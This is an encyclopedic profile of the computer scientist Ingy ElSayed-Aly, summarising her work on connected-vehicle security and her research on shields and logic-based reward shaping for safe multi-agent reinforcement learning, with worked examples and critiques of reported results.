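# Ingy ElSayed-Aly: research on safe reinforcement learning at the University of Virginia

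## Education, doctoral research and the ideas behind it

Ingy ElSayed-Aly is a computer scientist who completed a doctorate at the University of Virginia in 2024. ElSayed-Aly's doctoral research used formal methods, the mathematical specification and checking of systems, to make learning and planning agents safer. Lu Feng, the doctoral adviser, co-wrote all of ElSayed-Aly's papers on agent safety. The best-known of these, from 2021, gives a method for keeping agents out of unsafe situations during multi-agent reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In the multi-agent form, several agents learn at once in one environment. New work on the subject still cites the 2021 paper, for example *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

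### Cryptography and vehicle security

ElSayed-Aly's personal website from spring 2024 lists a bachelor's degree in computer science from the American University in Cairo (2017) and a summer 2016 research internship at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. The internship project concerned the one-time pad, a cipher that combines each message with a random key of the same length. Nobody can break the cipher if the sender uses each key only once, but reusing a key reveals information. ElSayed-Aly developed an algorithm that finds pairs of messages encrypted with the same key by comparing the leading bit of each character. This bit is always zero in plain ASCII text, so the leading bits of two encrypted messages agree at every character if the messages share a key, but only about half the time if they don't.

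ElSayed-Aly's first publications from Virginia were also about security, and came out of work with Yuan Tian, then in the engineering school there. ElSayed-Aly and Tian presented a poster on the security of home robots at a workshop in 2019. The larger project dealt with connected vehicles, cars that exchange radio messages with each other and with roadside equipment to avoid crashes. In *Evaluating the Dedicated Short-range Communication for Connected Vehicles against Network Security Attacks*, Le, Elsayed-Aly and colleagues (2020) attacked the most popular radio protocol for this purpose. They used real devices, two units made for vehicles and one roadside unit, whereas much of the earlier research had relied on simulation.

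Le and colleagues tried three attacks. In the first, the roadside unit jammed messages between the two vehicle units. Raising its power had no effect, but when it sent messages every 1 millisecond instead of every 100, the receiving unit got only 1.1 messages a second from the other vehicle, down from 10.4. They also report that message loss rose from 19% to 54.4%, but their own counts for the attack (106 messages received out of 193 sent) give a loss of 45%, so one of those numbers must be wrong.

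For the second attack, they moved the two vehicle units out of range of each other, which required only about 20 feet when there was no line of sight, and had the roadside unit relay messages between them. Each unit then behaved as if the other were nearby. The roadside unit could also alter the messages, since the devices neither encrypted nor signed them. This would matter for platoons, lines of vehicles that drive close together and rely on knowing the distance between them. In the third attack, one vehicle unit broadcast a false collision alert, to which a real car would presumably respond by braking.

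The devices were stationary throughout, came from one product line, and ran without the credential system that the US Department of Transportation was developing to authenticate messages. Le and colleagues respond that a user with valid credentials could still flood the channel, relay messages or send false ones. That seems right, at least for attacks that don't alter message contents.

### The doctorate

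ElSayed-Aly received a master's degree in computer science in 2021. By then ElSayed-Aly had moved from finding faults in an existing system to ruling some faults out in advance. ElSayed-Aly worked in the Link Lab, Virginia's research centre for cyber-physical systems, in which computers sense and control physical things such as cars or medical devices. Feng, ElSayed-Aly's adviser, describes the wider aim in a university profile, *Lu Feng*, as "mathematically rigorous guarantees" for the safety of such systems when they contain AI. Schmidt Sciences, in *Lu Feng*, now lists Feng under its Science of Trustworthy AI programme. ElSayed-Aly states a narrower interest in using formal methods for "safer and more reliable machine learning".

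The university's library dates ElSayed-Aly's dissertation, *Safe Sequential Decision Making in Uncertain Environments*, to 11 April 2024. Sequential decision making means choosing a series of actions where each one affects what is possible later. The first of the four chapters is about shields, components that check proposed actions and replace those that would break a safety requirement. The second is about deriving rewards from logical descriptions of a task. In the third, ElSayed-Aly computes the whole distribution of costs that a known system may incur, instead of the usual average, and the fourth extends this to models whose parameters are uncertain.

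The chapters differ mainly in how much prior knowledge of the environment they require. A shield needs a rough model of it. ElSayed-Aly introduces the reward method for cases where even a rough model is missing. The third chapter assumes that every state and transition is known, and the fourth loosens that assumption.

Most of this material also exists as papers. The shields appear in ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. The reward chapter corresponds to a technical report by ElSayed-Aly and Feng, *Logic-based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which dblp's *Ingy Elsayed-Aly*, an author page in a computer-science bibliography, lists only as a preprint. The cost distributions are the subject of Elsayed-Aly, Parker and Feng (2024), *Distributional Probabilistic Model Checking*. A later paper on rewards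 is Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2025), *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*. Another index page, *Ingy Elsayed-Aly*, from the site csauthors, has eight entries for 2020 to 2025, but two are supplementary archives for the 2024 paper and one is an earlier preprint of the 2025 paper. That leaves five pieces of research:

| Year | Work | Venue | ElSayed-Aly's position |
|---|---|---|---|
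| 2020 | Le and colleagues, on vehicle radio | Conference on Vehicle Technology and Intelligent Transport Systems | second of eight authors |
| 2021 | ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, on shields | Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems | first of six |
| 2022 | *Logic-based Reward Shaping* | technical report | first of two |
| 2024 | Elsayed-Aly and colleagues, on cost distributions | NASA Formal Methods Symposium | first of three |
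| 2025 | Kwon and colleagues, on rewards | Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence | second of three |

University, laboratory and bibliographic pages list no later position and no public statement on AI safety outside the research. The 2025 paper is not evidence of later employment, since its preprint dates from 2024.

### The collaborators

The idea of a shield for learning agents began outside Virginia. Two of the 2021 co-authors, Rüdiger Ehlers and Ufuk Topcu, had already helped introduce it for a single agent in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018). Ehlers had also written the 2016 paper on *Slugs*, a program for reactive synthesis, with Vasumathi Raman. Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a controller from a logical statement of what the controller must do, however its surroundings behave. Shields are computed with the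 same family of methods.

Suda Bharadwaj, who worked with Topcu at the University of Texas at Austin, brought experience with groups of agents. When several drones are about to break a joint requirement, a shield can usually prevent it in more than one way, depending on which drones it redirects. *Synthesis of minimum-cost shields for multi-agent systems* (Bharadwaj, Bloem, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2019) therefore assigns a cost to each interference and computes shields that minimise the cost or spread it fairly, with warehouse drones as the test case. *Online Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Raju, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2019) addresses the problem that a shield computed entirely at design time must allow for every possible behaviour of every agent, which soon becomes unmanageable, and requires every agent to know the state of all the others. ElSayed-Aly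 and colleagues judged the existing shields for multi-agent planning and coordination not directly applicable to agents that are still learning, and their 2021 paper aimed to fill that gap. Its remaining co-authors were Christopher Amato of Northeastern University and Feng.

David Parker of the University of Oxford joined for the 2024 paper. The paper extends PRISM, a widely used program for probabilistic model checking. This technique uses a known probabilistic model of a system to compute whether, or how well, the system meets a formal requirement.

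### Learning by trial and error, and the harm it can do

A simple example of a robot can explain the few basic concepts that all of this work uses. The robot starts in an office and has to fetch a parcel from a store room and bring it back. Between the two rooms is a landing with an open stairwell, where the robot chooses a direction and a speed. A fast move gets it across 19 times in 20, but otherwise it falls down the stairs and the attempt ends. A slow move never causes a fall, but it gets the robot across only half the time. Otherwise the robot stays on the landing and has to move again.

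This description is a Markov decision process, a model with states, actions, and probabilities for the state that follows each action. The states here are the office, the landing, the store room and the stairwell. Researchers write P(s, a, s′) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, so for a fast move from the landing, P is 0.05 for the stairwell and 0.95 for the room on the far side. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also attach labels to states, such as "stairs" or "office", so that logical requirements can refer to states by label.

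A policy is an agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation, for instance "always cross the landing slowly". Someone who knows all the probabilities can calculate the best policy without moving a wheel. Reinforcement learning is for the case where the robot does not know them. As Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the agent acts, receives a reward and an observation of the current state, and over many episodes arrives at a policy that usually maximises the expected reward. In symbols, the agent tries to maximise

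E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where rₜ is the reward at step t, E is the average over everything that might happen, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the robot gets a reward of −1 for each move, +10 for delivering the parcel and −5 for falling, with γ = 1 for simplicity. On the last crossing, with the parcel on board, going fast is worth −1 + 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 5 = 8.25 on average. Going slowly takes two moves on average and is worth −2 + 10 = 8. The best policy by this measure is to go fast, even though the robot falls down the stairs one time in twenty. With a penalty of 20 for a fall, the fast crossing is worth only 7.5, so the slow one is better. The two are equal at a penalty of exactly 10, which would be hard to guess without doing the calculation.

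Linear temporal logic, a formal language for requirements over time, avoids the guesswork by stating the requirement itself. It adds operators such as "next", "until", "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇) to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". For the robot, two formulas suffice:

- □¬stairs: the robot is never in the stairwell.
- ◇(store ∧ ◇office): at some point the robot is in the store room, and at that point or later it is in the office.

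Such a formula is true or false of a whole path through the states. If the robot violates □¬stairs, the violation can be detected at a definite moment, when the robot falls. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues concentrate on safety requirements of this kind. With the delivery formula, success can always be detected after finitely many steps. Logicians call such a formula co-safe, and it suits tasks that end.

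Software translates each formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states, which tracks whether the requirement is being met or has been broken as the robot moves. The automaton for □¬stairs needs two states, "fine" and "broken", and cannot leave "broken" once it gets there. The automaton for the delivery has three states, "not fetched", "fetched" and "delivered". A visit to the store room moves it from "not fetched" to "fetched", and arriving in the office counts as a delivery only after that.

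The delivery automaton also gives the robot the memory it needs. On the landing, the right direction depends on whether the robot has already been to the store room, which can't be determined from its position alone. A policy with one fixed action for each position would either never reach the store room or never get back. If the policy uses both position and automaton state, "landing, not fetched" and "landing, fetched" become different situations, and one fixed action for each is enough.

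None of this yet protects a robot that is still learning. It starts without an estimate of the one-in-twenty chance of falling, and without outside help it can get one only by driving fast. Könighofer and colleagues call this the balance between exploration, trying new actions to gather information, and exploitation, using the actions that have worked best so far. The chance of at least one fall in n fast crossings is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 64% for twenty crossings and 92% for fifty. Early luck does little to help. A robot that survives its first dozen fast crossings has averaged a reward of 9 for going fast, against about 8 for going slowly, so its experience favours continuing to drive fast.

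A bigger penalty does not help here either, since the robot first receives it after the fall. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues likewise argue that negative rewards cannot completely prevent collisions during learning, because agents have to explore even unsafe actions to learn what follows from them. This is harmless in a simulator, but robots or cars that learn in the physical world may break, and the outcome may be catastrophic. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the problem can continue after training, since an algorithm that finds reward-maximising policies does not necessarily guarantee that the agent will be safe in use.

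The problem is harder still when several robots share the same landing. Whether one robot's move is safe depends on what the others do at that moment, so a safety check has to consider the joint action, the combination of actions that all the robots choose at one time step. If each robot can choose from five actions, two robots have 25 joint actions and ten robots have almost ten million.

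## Shields that block unsafe actions by learning agents

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues extend the single-agent shields of Alshiekh and colleagues to joint actions, and then address the extra computation this requires. The shield checks every joint action before it takes effect, so the agents can explore from the first episode without carrying out unsafe actions.

### From a safety requirement to a shield

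The method needs two automata as inputs. One represents the safety requirement. The other is an environment abstraction, a simplified model of the environment with enough detail to judge whether actions are safe. For a team of rescue robots, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest building this model from low-resolution satellite images of the terrain. The robots couldn't plan their whole mission from such a model, so they would still have to learn.

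At each step, both automata read the same observation and joint action. Running them together gives a single automaton, their product, whose states record the situation in the abstraction and whether the requirement still holds. The product defines a two-player safety game. In each round the environment picks an observation, and the agents, acting as one player, respond with a joint action. The agents win if the game never enters an unsafe state. Because the environment is treated as an opponent, probabilities don't matter. The robot on the landing would lose by driving fast, since the environment can always pick the fall.

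The winning region, W, is the set of states from which the agents can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. A standard way to find it starts with all safe states and removes any state where the environment has a move that the agents can't answer without leaving the set. Removing one state may mean that others must be removed too, so the program repeats this step until nothing changes.

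The shield follows directly from W. Let g be the current game state, l the observation, a the proposed joint action and δ(g, l, a) the state that follows. The output rule is:

- If δ(g, l, a) is in W, output a.
- Otherwise, output a joint action ā for which δ(g, l, ā) is in W and which changes as few agents' actions as possible.

The shield follows two criteria for minimal interference. It corrects a joint action only if the action would violate the safety requirement or make a violation unavoidable, a criterion from the single-agent work. It also changes the actions of as few agents as possible, a criterion ElSayed-Aly and colleagues added for groups. Each agent whose action the shield changes receives a fixed penalty, which gives the learning algorithm some information about unsafe proposals.

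Their worked example is a corridor of six cells, with a blue agent in cell 3 and an orange one in cell 4. Each can move left, move right or stay. An agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching either end and −1 for a collision. The shield observes only d, blue's position minus orange's, which is −1 here. The requirement is

□¬(d = 0 ∨ (d = −1 ∧ ((stay, left) ∨ (right, left) ∨ (right, stay))) ∨ …),

where blue's action comes first in each pair and the dots stand for the mirror image at d = 1. Suppose blue proposes to stay and orange proposes to move left. That is (stay, left), which would put both in cell 3. The shield outputs (stay, stay) instead and gives orange a penalty of −1. Two other corrections, (stay, right) and (left, left), would also change only one action, and the criteria don't choose among the three. With (left, left), blue would take the penalty for a collision that orange's move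 would have caused.

The example also shows why the shield needs the winning region W and not just the formula. At d = −2, the formula forbids no joint action. But if both agents step into the empty cell between them, the next observation is d = 0, where no action can help. That state lies outside W, so the shield blocks the move.

### Many small shields instead of one

A centralized shield, which covers all agents, soon requires too much computation as agents are added. Four agents with five actions each have 625 joint actions, and the number of states multiplies as well. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a centralized shield for more than two agents on their test maps.

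Their answer is factored shielding, in which each shield covers one region of space and whichever agents are in it. In the corridor, one shield covers cells 1 to 3 and another covers cells 4 to 6. Each shield comes from its own, much smaller safety game. Because any agent might enter a region, its game allows for every combination of agents up to a fixed maximum, so the shields can be ready before learning starts.

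An agent crossing the border between two shields needs approval from both. When orange tries to move from cell 4 to cell 3, the algorithm splits this action into two requests, one to leave the right-hand shield and one to join the left-hand shield. The left-hand shield rejects its request because blue is staying in cell 3, but the right-hand shield, which monitors only its own cells, may well accept. A coordination step compares the two answers and, if they conflict, gives orange a default safe action, which here is to stay in cell 4. Staying could endanger an agent that was about to enter cell 4 from the right, so each shield keeps a cell closed until the agent in it has left.

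The scheme requires a default action that is safe at every border between regions. A car at speed has no such action because it cannot stop at once, as some robots can. Someone must also choose sensible regions, which ElSayed-Aly and colleagues did by hand.

### The guarantee and its condition

The shield keeps the agents safe because play starts in the winning region and never leaves it. Whatever the agents propose, the shield outputs an action that leads to another state in the region, and by the definition of the region such an action always exists. The agents therefore never violate the safety requirement. This guarantee doesn't depend on what the agents have learned or on the algorithm that trains them, so it holds from the first episode onward. For factored shields, there are three cases. If no agent crosses a border, each shield keeps its own region safe. If both shields accept a crossing,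 it is safe on both sides. If either shield rejects the crossing, the agent takes the default action, which the other shield already accounts for.

This proof is about the abstraction. It carries over to the actual environment only if the abstraction captures every danger that the requirement is about. Suppose an abstraction of the corridor tracks only the distance between blue and orange and assumes that every move succeeds. If blue is in cell 1, orange is in cell 2 and both try to move left, the abstraction predicts that they will stay one cell apart. But the wall stops blue, and orange runs into blue. Such mistakes are easy to make. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), who computed shields for similar grids with some help from ElSayed-Aly, admit in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that several early versions of their abstractions contained "subtle but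 serious bugs".

### Collisions and policy quality in the experiments

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tested shields on four grid maps with two agents each and on two navigation tasks with four agents each, running every experiment 10 times independently. On the maps, the agents have to reach their targets without colliding. An agent loses 1 point for each move, 10 for hitting a wall, and 30 for colliding with the other agent, and gains 100 for reaching its target. Each shield took less than two minutes to compute.

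They first checked whether a larger collision penalty would make shields unnecessary. With independent Q-learning, in which each agent learns as if the others were not there, collisions continued as the penalty rose, and the agents took more steps to reach their targets. On two maps, MIT and SUNY, the agents learned to give up on the targets to avoid the risk. With CQ-learning, which takes the other agent into account only where conflicts occur, collisions fell quickly at a fairly low penalty, but not to zero. The agents still chose random actions 5% of the time during evaluation, so some of the remaining collisions may be due to chance rather than a bad policy.

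Agents with shields had no collisions in any experiment. The difference was largest in the navigation tasks, which used factored shields and MADDPG, a deep multi-agent learning algorithm. Without shields, the agents averaged 207 collisions over 20,000 training episodes in the "cross" task and 14,419 in the "antipodal" task.

The paper also states that shielding does not compromise the quality of the learned policies. The average rewards on the grid maps support this only in part:

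| Map | Independent Q-learning, no shield | CQ-learning, no shield | CQ-learning, centralized shield | CQ-learning, factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | −10.20 | 89.53 | 93.85 | 93.74 |
| Pentagon | −19.17 | 88.96 | 88.44 | 84.88 |
| MIT | 77.33 | 30.38 | 73.94 | 37.96 |
| SUNY | −160.18 | 84.78 | 88.44 | 83.77 |

For CQ-learning, the centralized shield raised the reward on three maps and barely lowered it on the fourth. Factored shields raised it on two maps and lowered it on two. On the MIT map, agents with factored shields earned about half as much reward as agents with the centralized shield, although they needed only 1.6 more steps on average. With a penalty of 1 point per move, the extra steps account for very little of that gap, and the paper doesn't explain the rest.

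On the MIT map, unshielded independent Q-learning had no collisions and earned a higher reward than either shielded learner. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shielding, because the shielded learners used a different algorithm, CQ-learning, which was much worse on that map without a shield. Melcer and colleagues later ran a fairer test on the same four maps by giving independent Q-learning a shield. With fixed starting positions on MIT, a centralized shield barely lowered its reward, from 72.8 to 72.0. With random starting positions on the ISR map, the drop was larger, from 83.6 to 78.6.

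The antipodal task is the clearest exception in the 2021 paper. Unshielded MADDPG earned higher rewards there than the shielded version, but it also had those 14,419 collisions, and most people would accept lower rewards to avoid them. It would be more accurate to say that shields often reduce rewards only slightly and sometimes increase them.

### The claim to be first

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues say their work is the first to guarantee temporal-logic safety requirements in multi-agent reinforcement learning. In their discussion of related work, they make the broader claim that it is, to the best of their knowledge, the first safety-constrained method for multi-agent reinforcement learning.

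The broader claim is wrong, because *MAMPS* (Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019) had already given a provable safety guarantee for groups of agents with learned policies. The method gives each robot a backup policy, such as braking as hard as possible. Before every step, a simulation checks whether all the robots could still brake to a safe stop after following their learned policies for one more step. Any robot that couldn't must brake now. Since a braking robot may block another's path, the check repeats until it finds a safe combination of robots that brake and robots that follow their learned policies. If necessary, every robot brakes.

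In tests with four agents and four obstacles, agents trained with MADDPG alone were safe less than half the time, even though their training penalized collisions. Agents using MAMPS were always safe. Groups of three agents using MAMPS reached their goals almost as often as unshielded agents, but groups of four reached them much less often.

Zhang and colleagues' method differs in that it protects robots that have finished training in simulation, and it assumes an exact, deterministic model of how the robots move. It does not use temporal logic or guarantee safety during training. Given these differences, the narrower claim still holds.

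### Removing the limits of the 2021 shields

Both kinds of shield in the 2021 paper need agents to communicate, so a radio failure would disable either. A centralized shield must receive every proposed action before any agent moves. Melcer (2025) points out in *Safe Multi-Agent Learning via Shielding in Decentralized Environments* that factored shields still need local communication within regions and at their borders.

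Melcer and colleagues remove this need by splitting a finished centralized shield into one shield per agent. For each situation, their algorithm starts from a single safe joint action and tries adding actions for one agent at a time. It keeps an addition only if every resulting combination is safe and each agent can still work out the shield's next state without hearing from the others. In the corridor at d = −1, starting from (stay, stay), blue could also get "left" and orange could also get "right", so neither may approach the other. These shields allow four of the six joint actions that the formula permits at that distance and block the two in which one agent follows the other.

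Splitting the shield made it only slightly more restrictive on the test maps. Out of 25 joint actions, the centralized shield allowed 23.3 on average and the split version allowed 22.1. There were no collisions with either. Rewards were mostly similar, although on the Pentagon map with random starts the split version earned 80.3 and the centralized one 88.4. The scaling problem remains, because the method has to compute the centralized shield first. For two agents on a grid, that shield had 71,130 states before redundant ones were removed.

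The split also requires every agent to observe the same safety-relevant facts. Melcer describes later work for agents that observe different facts. That work encodes the choice of safe actions as one large logical formula and uses a solver to search for a solution, though no method can find a shield for every such environment. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) continues work on this setting.

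Factored shields also make agents waste time waiting at borders. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) uses shields that move with the agents. Each agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states the agent can reach in the next k steps. Shields merge when agents come close and split again when they move apart. On grid maps with four agents, the agents took fewer steps than with factored shields. In continuous navigation tasks, up to 12 agents had no collisions in testing when the shields had a correct model of the agents' movement.

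Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, object that looking only k steps ahead does not guarantee safety forever. This seems right, because if a vehicle needs more than k steps to brake, its shield may let it enter a state from which a crash is already unavoidable. Also, if all agents gather in one place, their shields merge into a centralized shield, which requires as much computation as if it had been centralized from the start.

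Brorholt and colleagues also note that factored shields save little when many agents interact. They study a line of cars in which each must keep a safe distance from the one in front. A shield for one car alone can't exist, because the car can't prevent the one behind from hitting it, and a damaged car can't control its distance to the car ahead. They let each car's shield assume that the car behind will not crash into it, which the shield of the car behind guarantees. With a reduced maximum distance, computing a centralized shield for three cars took 78 minutes, compared with 3 seconds for the separate shields. At the full distance, they stopped the centralized computation after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. A person still has to find the guarantees, which they call "an art", and supply them in an order that avoids circular reasoning.

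*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) automates part of this search. A contract here is a set of promises, one per agent, that together imply the safety requirement. For example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, only (1, 1) is unsafe, and (1, 0) earns the most. If each agent's shield has to guard against anything the other agent might do, both shields must forbid 1, which rules out the best outcome. If the second agent promises always to choose 0, the first can safely choose 1. The algorithm checks all promises in a contract at once, so two agents may rely on each other without a fixed order. During training, a selection rule tries the contracts that passed the check and increasingly favours those with the highest recent team reward.

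They tested this in six environments, three of which have no ordinary separate shields for the chosen requirement. In one of these three, two agents stand on pressure plates to hold doors open for a third, which must always have a way back. Without a guarantee from the door-holders, the third agent could never safely go through. Where ordinary separate shields do exist, agents using contracts earned more reward than agents using those shields, and came close to a learner that controls all agents centrally. The agents don't need to communicate while they act, but during training they must occasionally agree on which contract to use.

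The method still assumes that a finite abstraction represents safety exactly and that each agent can determine its permitted actions from its own observations. It can recover the best safe behaviour only if one of the candidate contracts allows it. For the door task, the search considered only two candidates. The default tests had only two or three agents, so they provide little evidence about large groups.

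All of these methods still need a good model. When Xiao and colleagues had their system learn its model, the safety rate with eight agents stayed above 90%, which is far from a guarantee. Melcer likewise expects shields learned without a prior model to prevent violations only on a "best-effort basis".

The shields in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chatterji and Acar, 2024) offer a weaker guarantee. They make each action less likely in proportion to its estimated risk, which makes behaviour safer on average but not at every step. If the robot on the landing chose fast and slow moves equally often, and fast moves were 95% safe and slow moves completely safe, such a shield would lower the share of fast moves only from 50% to 48.7%.

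*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* replaces exact transition probabilities with a set of possible ones, which can be estimated by sampling. Its shield allows all policies that are safe under every possibility in the set, and no others. So far the method covers only a single agent.

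## Rewards derived from logical task descriptions

The second chapter of ElSayed-Aly's dissertation uses the logical formula to compute rewards when even the rough model that a shield needs is missing. Agents receive a reward for behaviour that fulfils the formula and a penalty for behaviour that breaks it. A shield needs a model to predict what could happen next, but computing these rewards only requires the software to recognise what has just happened.

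The reward method loses the safety guarantee that shields provide. A penalty only discourages unsafe actions that a shield would block, and larger collision penalties did not ensure safety in tests by ElSayed-Aly and colleagues. The reward method can therefore replace shields only where some violations during training are acceptable, such as in a simulator.

Unlike shields, rewards can get a task done. A robot that has not yet delivered its parcel might still deliver it later, so no finite stretch of behaviour breaks the requirement "eventually deliver the parcel". A shield can at most block actions that would make delivery impossible, such as draining the battery.

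### From a formula to a reward

The simplest reward is 1 if the agent satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) show in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* that this is enough for tasks with a fixed time limit. If the agent receives the reward when time runs out, the policy with the highest expected reward is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

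Without a time limit, the policy that earns the most reward can differ from the one most likely to meet the requirement. In an example from Jothimurugan and colleagues, one action reaches the goal at once half the time and otherwise leaves the agent stuck forever. Another action leads to a waiting state, from which the agent reaches the goal with a small probability ε at each step. The second action is better for the requirement "eventually reach the goal", since it succeeds with certainty. But if the agent gets a reward of 1 for every step at the goal, with a discount factor γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the first action is worth 4.5 and the second only 0.74. Raising γ to 0.999 reverses the order, but how high γ must be depends on ε, which isn't known in advance.

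An agent that gets a reward only at the end must first complete the task by luck, which may take a very long time. Reward shaping adds or redesigns rewards so that the agent gets useful feedback earlier. This can go wrong. In *ARMS*, Abboud and Gal (2026) found that some agents navigating a grid learned to move back and forth to collect the same small reward repeatedly. A well-known remedy gives each state s a value φ(s) and adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, which provably leaves the best policies unchanged.

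Many logic-based methods use reward machines, which are finite-state machines that read the labels of the states an agent visits and determine which rewards currently apply. Like the automaton for the parcel delivery, a reward machine keeps track of what the agent has already done. An earlier method for teams, by Cyrus Neary and others, splits a team's reward machine into one task per agent, so it works only for tasks that can be split completely.

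### One automaton for the whole team

ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2022), in *Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, leave the task in one piece. Their main example has two agents, two buttons (a and b) and two goals (g₁ and g₂). The agents must press both buttons at the same time and only then go to their goals. Nothing in the environment stops them from skipping the buttons, so this rule exists only in the formula:

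((◇a ∧ ¬g₁) U (a ∧ b)) ∧ ((◇b ∧ ¬g₂) U (a ∧ b)) ∧ ◇□g₁ ∧ ◇□g₂

Here U means "until". The first two parts require the agents to stay away from the goals until they have pressed both buttons together. The last two require that each goal eventually becomes permanently occupied.

A single automaton tracks the team's progress, and each agent's state is extended with the automaton's current state. At every time step:

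1. Each agent chooses an action based on its own position and the automaton state.
2. The agents move, and the software pools the labels of all their new positions.
3. The automaton changes state according to the pooled labels.
4. All agents receive the same reward, which depends on the automaton's move, and update their policies.

Suppose the first agent reaches button a while the second is still on its way. The pooled labels contain only a, so the automaton doesn't advance, and the first agent can learn to wait. When the second agent reaches b, the labels contain both a and b, and the automaton advances to a new state. Both agents see this state and can learn to leave for their goals when they are in it. If either had gone to its goal early, the automaton would have entered a trap state and both would have received a large penalty.

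No finite observation can show that an agent will stay at its goal forever, so the parts with ◇□ require an additional action that changes only the automaton state and moves no agent. By taking it, the agents guess that the goals will stay occupied from then on. If the guess is right, the team keeps receiving a reward of 1 − γ_B, where γ_B is a separate discount factor for these rewards. Over an infinite future, the discounted rewards add up to exactly 1. If the guess is wrong, the automaton enters the trap state.

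ElSayed-Aly and Feng first tried giving each agent a separate automaton. This failed because an agent's automaton could not reach its accepting states without the labels that the other agent triggered. Also, if the second agent's task was only to wait for a and then go to g₂, it could leave without pressing b, so the first agent could never finish. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) returns to one automaton per agent, but runs them together and records their combined state.

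The shared automaton makes a joint model of all agents unnecessary. On a grid of 25 cells with a seven-state automaton, each agent has to learn what to do in 25 × 7 = 175 states, however many agents there are. A joint model would have 25² × 7 = 4,375 states for two agents and about 2.7 million for four.

This saving relies on the assumption that one agent's state and actions don't affect another's. The assumption holds in the button task, where agents influence each other only through the automaton, but not for robots that can block a corridor or crash into each other. An agent that knows only its own position and the automaton state usually can't tell whether another agent is about to enter the same cell, so the method is poorly suited to preventing collisions, which was the main use of the 2021 shields.

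### Experiments with the shared automaton

ElSayed-Aly and Feng tested the method on three small grids where a move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise takes the agent to a random adjacent cell. They compared independent Q-learning with and without the automaton. Agents without the automaton got hand-written rewards of 2 for an intermediate step, such as pressing both buttons together, and 10 for reaching a goal.

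| Task | Rewarded automaton transitions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons, formula above | 1 | more reliable than hand-written rewards, but returns varied widely |
| Buttons, second formula | 5 | better returns and convergence than with the first formula |
| Collect two flags, then go to the goals | 6 | converged, while hand-written rewards did not, even with longer training |
| Meet at two adjacent cells, then go to the goals | 5 | both converged and varied widely, with a higher average for the automaton |

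These results are encouraging but hard to interpret. They are learning curves, with each method's returns rescaled separately so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. A higher curve therefore means that agents came closer to the best return under their own reward, not necessarily that they completed the task more often. In the button task, for example, the hand-written reward gives agents 10 points for going straight to a goal. The report gives no completion rates and mentions no repeated runs. It describes the method as scalable in the number of agents, but none of the tasks requires more than two.

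The most useful finding may be the difference between the two button formulas. The second is

◇((a ∧ b) ∧ ○◇((g₁ ∨ ○◇g₁) ∧ (g₂ ∨ ○◇g₂))),

where ○ means "at the next step". In general it is a weaker requirement, because it doesn't forbid an early visit to a goal. But agents in these grids can't move again after reaching a goal, so one that goes early can never help to press both buttons, and the two formulas demand the same behaviour in practice. The first has only one rewarded transition, so an episode earns everything or nothing. The second also rewards partial progress, thanks to a redundant way of writing it. "g₁ now, or eventually g₁ from the next step on" means the same as "eventually g₁", but leads the software to build an automaton with more rewarded transitions.

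Users of the method thus have to choose between formulas with the same meaning based on how well agents learn from them, which brings back some of the guesswork that logic was supposed to remove. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this problem by presenting a program that rewrites a task description to make learning easier, along with a proof that any behaviour satisfying the new version also satisfies the original.

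ElSayed-Aly and Feng list further limitations. If two agents make conflicting bets in the same step, the agent that comes first in a fixed order takes priority, and such conflicts become more likely as the team grows. The agents must also share the automaton state at every step. In an attempt with a different learning algorithm and a food-gathering task, the agents learned nothing. ElSayed-Aly and Feng suspect an error in their changes to the software but did not confirm it.

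In *HypRL*, Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2025) raise the broader objections that a single automaton cannot capture dependencies between agents and may lead to an explosion in the number of states. The first objection is too strong, since the button task itself involves a dependency between agents. However, the logic used by Hsu and colleagues can express requirements that linear temporal logic can't, such as "for every path the firefighter might take, the medic has a suitable path". The second objection is more serious. Although the method never builds the joint model, the automaton can become very large. If a team has to collect ten flags in any order, the automaton needs a different state for each combination of flags already collected, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

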